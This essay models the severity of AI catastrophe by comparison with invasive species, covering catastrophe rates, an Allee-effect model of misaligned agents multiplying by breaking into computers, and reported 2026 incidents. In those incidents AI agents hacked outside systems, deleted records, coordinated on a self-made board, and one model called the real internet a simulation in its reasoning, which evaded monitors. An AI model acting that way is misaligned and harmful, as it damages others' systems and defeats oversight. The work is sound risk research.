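In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt, who works on AI, used invasive species to look for the causes of catastrophes and human history to estimate how often they happen. Steinhardt compiled a list of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour that had killed at least 0.1% of the people alive at the time. Since 1500, 11 of these events have killed at least 1% within a decade, a rate of about 0.02 a year.

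Above that level, the frequency of events falls in proportion to $1/r$, where $r$ is the fraction of people killed:

$$\text{events per year that kill at least } r \approx 0.02 \times \frac{1\%}{r}$$

Events that kill at least 10% of humanity should therefore happen about 0.002 times a year, which gives a 5% chance of one in the next 25 years.

This severity term is a whole distribution, though it describes human catastrophes in general, not AI. It is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, cut off at the point where everyone is dead. Under it, an event that has killed 1% of people has a one in ten chance of reaching 10%. Events that kill between 10% and 100% of humanity account for as many expected deaths as the far more common events that kill between 1% and 10%.

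The upper part of the curve is based on very few cases. At a rate of 0.002 a year, we would expect only about one event since 1500 to have killed 10% of humanity. At the lower end, the curve predicts 0.2 events a year that kill at least 0.1% of people, but the recorded rate is 0.08. Steinhardt suggests that the true distribution may be lognormal or that smaller events are missing from the records.

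Steinhardt discusses invasive species while looking for what the causes of extinctions and human catastrophes have in common. One group of causes is natural events that start out large, such as changes in climate. Another is coordinated groups of people who seek land or power. A third is novel, well-adapted organisms, including invasive species, new diseases and new predators. These organisms copy themselves, so a small introduction can grow into a large problem.

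Most predators and diseases never cause an extinction. According to the analysis, prey evolve defences as predators improve, and when prey become scarce, the predators starve and the prey recover. A predator usually eliminates a species only if it reaches animals that have not adapted to it and has other food while they disappear. Similarly, a disease that kills too many of its hosts runs out of them, unless it can survive for a long time outside them or in another species that it doesn't kill.

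Steinhardt thinks AI has several of these dangerous properties. It can copy itself and adapt quickly to new data, people have not adapted to it, and it could learn to coordinate in much larger groups than humans can. But earlier technologies have not caused catastrophes on this scale, and AI could help prevent famines. Overall, Steinhardt raises the 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 10 percentage points to account for AI. This increase is a personal judgement and does not use any estimate of the share of invaders that are harmful.

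The analysis does not establish whether more intelligent species often drive less intelligent ones to extinction. The reference class of "relatively superintelligent" species is meant to answer this, but Freitas-Groff knew of no species other than humans that had caused widespread extinction.

### Illustrations without a rate

An essay from January 2026 lists thirteen ways artificial superintelligence could go wrong and pairs each with cases where a similar pattern has already done serious harm. It places invasive species under takeovers by a more capable party, alongside the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and the rise of the East India Company. The examples are rabbits in Australia, brown tree snakes on Guam and rats on oceanic islands. Each shows how a few arrivals with a local advantage and fast reproduction can dominate an ecosystem.

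The essay uses cases that ended badly, so it leaves out small introductions that had little effect, such as the Eurasian tree sparrow's. Its examples help readers picture the mechanism, but they don't show how often it operates.

Other sources make the comparison more briefly. An appendix to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) contrasts viewing a dangerous AI agent as an "idiot savant" with viewing it as selfish or as an invasive species. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports on a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about AI systems that could evolve. The worry is that any imperfect attempt to stop such systems from reproducing would favour the ones best at escaping, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

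*Against most AI risk analogies* objects that people often mistake analogies for arguments. An analogy can seem to rest on a specific, credible model of AI when it does not.

Some researchers have started to build explicit models from ecology. Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, derive three indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, ask when a group of misaligned AI agents could grow by breaking into computers and starting more agents there. They borrow the strong Allee effect, in which a population shrinks below a critical size and grows above it because its members help one another. (The idea goes back to experiments in the 1930s, which found that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone.)

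In their model, $N$ agents work together on each attempt to add more:

$$\tau \frac{dN}{dt} = N\left[\kappa\, p(N) - \mu\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is the length of an attempt, $p(N)$ is its chance of success, $\kappa$ is the number of new agents per existing agent after a success, and $\mu$ is the fraction of agents lost during the attempt. Suppose a success adds two agents for each existing one and defenders shut down 20% of agents during each attempt. The group then grows only if its attempts succeed more than 10% of the time. If a group of 10 agents succeeds 5% of the time and a group of 100 succeeds 15% of the time, the small group dies out and the large one grows, even though the individual agents are equally capable.

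Crawley and Tanaka conclude that safety tests on a few agents can't show that a large population is safe, and they recommend testing gradually larger groups in controlled conditions. Their model covers the establishment and spread stages of an invasion. It is therefore relevant to $P(A)$, the chance that AI agents act against their overseers' wishes and persist, but it has no variable for the damage the agents do.

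## Whether the share of harmful invaders can inform the severity of AI risk

None of the estimates so far uses the harmful share of established species as its severity term. The step is easy to make, though, and the result would be fairly reassuring. The argument has four premises:

1. An AI system that acts against its overseers' wishes and persists is like an alien species that has established.
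2. Ecologists have measured well how often established species do severe harm.
3. Severe ecological harm corresponds to an AI catastrophe.
4. Future AI systems of this kind are like random draws from past invaders.

If all four are true, then

$$P(L \ge c \mid A) \approx P(H \ge h \mid E) \approx 0.6\%$$

The left side is the severity term, where $c$ is the level at which a loss counts as a catastrophe. The right side is the harmful share, where the threshold $h$ is the local extinction of a native species.

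### Persistence in AI systems and in species

An established species sustains its own population, so its closest AI counterpart is a population of agents rather than a single program left running. Crawley and Tanaka count an AI system as a member of a population only if it is running and can help add more members. A copy of a model's weights on another server doesn't count until it meets both conditions. This is close to what ecologists mean by establishment, since the population lasts only if it adds members at least as fast as it loses them.

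However, an AI system could do great damage without establishing. The fox on Garden Island had an impact although there was no fox population, and an agent could disable a hospital network in an afternoon before anyone stopped it. A defender of the argument can treat such cases separately:

$$\text{risk} = P(A) \times S_A + P(B) \times S_B$$

Here $B$ is a harmful act by an AI system that does not persist, and $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the two severity terms. This works, but the share of harmful invaders could then inform only $S_A$.

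A more serious problem is that most established species persist because nobody tries to remove them. People released the tree sparrows of St. Louis on purpose, for example. But people will presumably try to shut down an AI system that acts against its overseers' wishes, so one that persists may be more like a rat population that has survived an eradication campaign. People mostly try to eradicate species that are already doing harm, so the harmful share among species that survive these attempts would be far above 0.6%.

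An AI system might also persist because nobody has noticed it, or because it does too little damage to be worth pursuing. The ordinary share of harmful invaders is a better guide in those cases. The severity term therefore depends on why the system persisted, which the comparison with established species does not determine.

### How the answer changes with the threshold and the species

The documented shares are minimum estimates, and they depend heavily on how much harm counts:

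| Documented harm | Share of established species | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Any harm | 9.5% | 11 |
| Negative effect on a native species | 4.4% | 23 |
| Decline of a native population, or worse | 2.1% to 2.7% | 37 to 48 |
| Local extinction of a native species | 0.6% | 170 |
| Global extinction of a native species | 0.14% | 730 |

Including harm that recent arrivals have yet to cause would at most double the 0.6%, if the older invaders won't become more harmful. By comparison, the share at the top of the table is nearly 70 times the share at the bottom.

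The choice of species matters about as much. Alien plants have caused 187 documented local extinctions, and at least 17,700 plant species have become established. Even if a different plant was responsible for each extinction, only about 1% of established plants would have caused one.

Mammal predators on islands are far more dangerous. In the study of island birds that Freitas-Groff used, each additional predator species raised a native bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.58 percentage points. If losses are independent, the chance that a predator eliminates at least one bird species on an island with 200 of them is

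$$1 - (1 - 0.0058)^{200} \approx 69\%$$

On an island with 50 native bird species, the chance is 25%. Real losses probably cluster on a few vulnerable islands, which would lower both figures, but both would have to fall a lot to match the figure for plants.

The severity term depends on which invader a misaligned AI system is compared to. It is below 1% if the comparison is to a typical established species, which is a plant, but could be above 50% if the comparison is to a rat arriving among ground-nesting birds. Better ecological data can't settle which comparison is right.

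The philosopher Hans Reichenbach wrote in 1949 that a single event can belong to many reference classes, which give it different probabilities. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes him but argues that this isn't really a problem, since people construct probabilities with models instead of discovering one true value for each event. Even on that view, forecasters need to tell good models from bad ones. They normally do this by comparing predictions with outcomes, but there are no outcomes yet for AI systems that persist against their overseers' wishes.

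Freitas-Groff discusses the related complaint that forecasters end up playing "reference-class tennis", with each side picking the class that suits it. The reply is that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class a high or low estimate relies on. Here, the low estimate relies on plants, the largest group of established species, but Freitas-Groff left them out as too unlike AGI.

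### What an AI catastrophe corresponds to

The local extinction of a native species has at least two possible human counterparts. If we compare humanity to the native species, the counterpart is the death of everyone in a region, which is far worse than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the threshold for catastrophic risk in the California law mentioned earlier. We could instead compare a human society to the whole ecosystem. Losing one species out of hundreds is then more like losing one trade or institution, which few people would call a catastrophe.

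The share of established species that have caused a global extinction, 0.14%, isn't comparable to the chance of human extinction, because it counts invaders that eliminated any native species, and humanity is one particular species. These invaders caused 186 extinctions, or about 0.006 for each of the 32,146 established species on which the percentage is based. If each established species met 200 native species, the average chance that it would eliminate any particular one would be about 0.003%.

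That figure is probably much too low for people, because if a misaligned AI system came into serious conflict with any species, it would be with humans rather than with one chosen at random from 200. People control the computers and electricity it needs, and they are the only species that would try to shut it down.

Comparing monetary costs is more direct. The 20 costliest invaders in InvaCost have cost an average of more than $12 billion each since 1960. If these were the only species to have cost more than $1 billion, they would be 0.05% of established species. The true number is uncertain because most species have no cost records, and because the recorded costs built up over decades, while the law is about single events.

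Across the thresholds for harm that might match the one used for AI, the share of harmful invaders runs from 0.003% to 9.5%, a range of more than three orders of magnitude. The choice of threshold therefore matters even if a severity term needs only the right order of magnitude.

### Borrowing a distribution from invaders

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that there are no historical precedents, or even close analogies, for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. If so, it is a mistake to treat future AI systems as if they were sampled from past invasive species, whichever species we choose.

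Risk analysts sometimes borrow data from one kind of system to study another. In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) proposes doing this where data on AI are scarce. One example is a warehouse that replaces conventional picking robots with AI-driven ones. The analyst starts with the delays the old robots caused, adds a small chance $\varepsilon$ of an extreme failure, and refits the model as records of the new robots come in.

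A similar formula can combine the invaders with the possibility that AI is nothing like them. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the comparison fails, and $q$ the chance of catastrophe if it does:

$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid A) = (1 - \varepsilon) \times 0.6\% + \varepsilon q$$

If $\varepsilon$, the chance that the comparison fails, is 5% and $q$ is 50%, the result is about 3.1%, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the second term. With the same $q$, the data on invaders account for more than half of the total only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 1.2%. Nobody should be 99% sure that misaligned AI systems behave like a random sample of established plants and animals, so the answer depends mostly on $\varepsilon$ and $q$, which we can't estimate from the ecological data.

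Perrier's method also works best when the two systems are closely related and the new one soon produces its own records. Warehouse operators can refit a model using thousands of minor delays, but nobody can refit a model of global catastrophes that way.

### Reasons for AI to do less or more harm than an invader

People design AI systems and can correct their behavior by retraining them, which they can't do with invasive species. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a test in 2026. When Anthropic recreated parts of the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. This is progress, but 30% is still high, and Anthropic found no definitive root cause of the behavior.

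More importantly, better designs mostly reduce the chance that an AI system will act against its overseers' wishes. The severity term applies once a system has done so and persisted, and by then its developers may no longer be able to retrain it.

People's ability to respond affects severity more directly. People can disconnect computers, fix security flaws and share warnings within hours, whereas the birds of Guam couldn't work out what was killing them or organize against it. For AI systems like today's, this ability is probably the best reason to expect less harm than the worst invaders have done.

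A response still depends on someone noticing the problem. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government data portal on 19 June 2026. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review, but didn't email the agency until 10 September. The agency took nearly 36 hours to see the email. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch behaviour like that seen in its own incidents. But new monitors that check a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model described the real internet as a simulation in its reasoning.

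AI systems also depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. According to *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, a predator can usually eliminate its prey only if it has other food. An AI system that needed human workers would have a similar reason to keep them alive, though that reason would weaken as machines took over the work.

AI capabilities are rising quickly, so a severity estimate based on past cases, even past AI cases, could soon be out of date. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, estimates that the length of task that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, or grows about eightfold a year. By contrast, the brown tree snakes on Guam today are much like the ones that arrived around 1949.

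AI systems can copy themselves, and unlike a newborn rat, a copy doesn't have to grow up and can start with everything the original has learned. Larger groups may also be able to do things that smaller ones can't. In one example from Crawley and Tanaka, 16 agents succeed in 10% of their attempts to add more agents but need to succeed in 20% to maintain their numbers. If each doubling of the group reduces the chance of failure by about 2.4%, a group of more than 463 agents would grow. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results for cybersecurity tasks only cover groups of up to 16. Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that current agents are close to the number needed for a group to grow.

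Human defences and AI's dependence on people make today's agents look less dangerous than a predator introduced to an island. Both would offer much less protection against a system that outperformed people at most tasks, including avoiding detection.

### Conflicts that end without catastrophe

Some sceptics argue more generally that the severity term should be low because agents with conflicting goals usually settle into a stable relationship that isn't catastrophic for either. For example, gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young, even though the wolves could easily eat them. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away and find it easier to catch rodents near the monkeys. People and jellyfish can hurt each other, but they mostly keep apart because fighting isn't worth it. People ignore most plankton.

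On this view, greater capability doesn't make catastrophe more likely. A more capable AI system could eliminate people more easily, but it could also avoid them or trade with them more easily. Even ants could do useful work for people in small spaces if we could communicate with them, and an advanced AI system would have no trouble communicating with us.

The argument is a good reply to the assumption that misalignment always ends in disaster. A system with the wrong goals can still gain more from cooperating or keeping its distance than from conflict. But the argument doesn't justify a figure as low as 0.6%, for several reasons.

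Most pairs of species barely interact, so counting all of them makes peaceful outcomes look more common than they are among real competitors. An AI system that persists would probably use the same computers and power supplies as people, so the better comparison is with species that need the same resources. Nobody has counted how often those relationships end badly.

Indifference can also cause extinctions. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* cites research that ranks habitat destruction as the largest cause of current extinctions. People who clear a forest for farmland rarely want its frogs to die out. The sceptics accept this, but it means they can't count indifference as a safe outcome without knowing what the more powerful party is doing.

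The stable relationships we see today may also be a biased sample, since a species that failed to adjust could have died out. Geladas and wolves have had a long time to adjust to each other. During the extinctions of 50,000 to 10,000 years ago, Africa lost the smallest share of its mammals, probably because they had evolved alongside humans. Large mammals elsewhere had not evolved alongside skilled human hunters, and many died out after meeting them. Humanity's first encounter with a powerful AI system would be more like that of the mammals outside Africa, because we would have had no long period of adjustment.

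Finally, the sceptics count domestication as a non-catastrophic outcome, though many people would consider it a catastrophe if humans survived but permanently lost control of their future. Whether most conflicts end without catastrophe therefore depends on whether losing power counts as one. Freitas-Groff's estimates for the share of human resources that AGI would control average roughly 16% to 26%, much higher than the estimates for extinction.

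### Why a share can't give the expected loss

As with the costs of invasive species, knowing the exact share of cases that pass a threshold is not enough to calculate the expected loss. Suppose that 0.6% of persisting AI systems cause more than 50 deaths. If every such catastrophe kills 100 people, the expected loss is 0.6 deaths per system. But if one in 100 of these catastrophes instead kills all 8 billion people, the expected loss is about 480,000 deaths per system.

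*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes one way AI losses could become this uneven. If random fluctuations push an AI system across a critical threshold, the system can change state abruptly, and the distribution of outcomes can become heavy-tailed. The critical number of agents in Crawley and Tanaka's model is such a threshold.

Using the whole distribution of harm from invaders, rather than only the share that cause major harm, would still understate the worst losses AI could cause. An invader can destroy only what it finds where it lives, while an AI system connected to the internet could do damage in every country at once. The most extreme losses have the greatest effect on the average, so this error would matter more than one elsewhere in the distribution.

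### Many establishments and copies of one model

A low chance of severe harm in each case doesn't imply a low total risk. If 100 AI systems persist independently and each has a 0.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1 - (1 - 0.006)^{100} \approx 45\%$$

The same calculation gives these results for other numbers and other shares:

| Independent establishments | 9.5% each | 0.6% each | 0.14% each |
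|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 6% | 1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 45% | 13% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 75% |

Biological invasions have already followed this pattern. Very few established species have caused a global extinction, but invaders contributed to most extinctions with a known cause. Nobody knows how many misaligned AI systems will persist, so the 100 is only an illustration. The number that persist belongs to the likelihood side of a risk estimate, and knowing only the severity isn't enough to tell whether the total risk is low.

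The AI systems are also unlikely to be independent of one another. Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a single defect could affect a large part of the economy. They point out that human employees can fall for scams too, but no single update changes all of them at once.

Suppose that the 100 systems are copies of one model and always behave alike. The chance of any catastrophe falls from 45% to 0.6%, but if one happens, all 100 systems cause it. The expected number of systems that cause a catastrophe is 0.6 either way. If the systems are instead copies of three different models, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1.8%.

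Similar copies therefore make a catastrophe less likely but larger. This raises the expected damage if 100 simultaneous failures do more than 100 times the damage of one. That is plausible, because they could overwhelm the people who respond to them. The calculation also assumes that each system's chance of catastrophe stays at 0.6% however many systems there are. If copies work together, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model, the chance could rise with their number.

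### The AI agent incidents of 2026

A few AI agents have already broken into real systems, and these incidents are more direct evidence about AI than invasive species are. The main source, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), covers four incidents during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. OpenAI has disclosed incidents of its own, including breaches of the Australian portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

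| AI system | Reported outcome |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 outside systems installed malicious software, and the model got into a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The model downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Anthropic research model | The model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |
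| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | The agent read non-public files |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | The agents breached the platform and four accounts on other services |

The harm was limited in every case. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records, deleted data or kept its access to the Medicare portal, though *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Australian prime minister criticised the company's response. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, none of the four additional intrusions was as large or severe as the Hugging Face breach. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single copy of a model that was still pursuing its assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight. The agents in the Hugging Face breach, by contrast,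 worked together and shared their findings on a message board they had set up.

None of the agents seems to have become established. Anthropic's test runs each ended after about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In ecological terms, these were escapes that died out, so they are better evidence about harm from AI systems that don't persist than about the severity term for those that do.

Six incidents is also a very small sample. If they were independent draws from a fixed distribution, and 39% of such incidents were catastrophic, we would still have a 5% chance of seeing no catastrophe. Ruling out a share above 0.6% with the same confidence would take about 500 incidents without a catastrophe. Even then, the rare catastrophes that remained possible could account for nearly all of the expected loss.

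Luck played a part in at least one outcome. When Anthropic reran its research model from points in the middle of the incident, the model usually kept attacking instead of stopping. Reruns like this are an advantage over ecology, where researchers can't repeat an invasion under identical conditions. But they show only what the model would do next, not how much damage would follow in the real world.

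Larger collections of incidents have similar gaps. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses severity ratings for 1,498 incidents in a tracker run at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) had a rating of 1 and 10 (0.7%) had the top rating of 5. The similarity between this 0.7% and the share of established species that have eliminated a native one is meaningless, because the 0.7% is a share of reported incidents, the largest group of which involved people using AI maliciously, and a rating of 5 has no fixed relation to a local extinction.

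AI incidents may also be becoming rarer relative to use while the worst ones become more severe. Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, although they call the data noisy. Over a similar period, the worst harms went from a chatbot inventing a refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found weaker evidence of the same pattern in self-driving vehicles. The number of incidents had levelled off, while a severity-weighted measure was still rising, though the rise fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.078).

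Some incidents may never become public. Fortune (2026) reported that no US law required OpenAI to disclose incidents like these, though the EU's AI Act might. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, a far more thorough search than any for harmful invaders, and found no further cases as severe as its four. But the search covered only one company's records and the models that existed at the time. Anthropic said the four incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of such failures can be.
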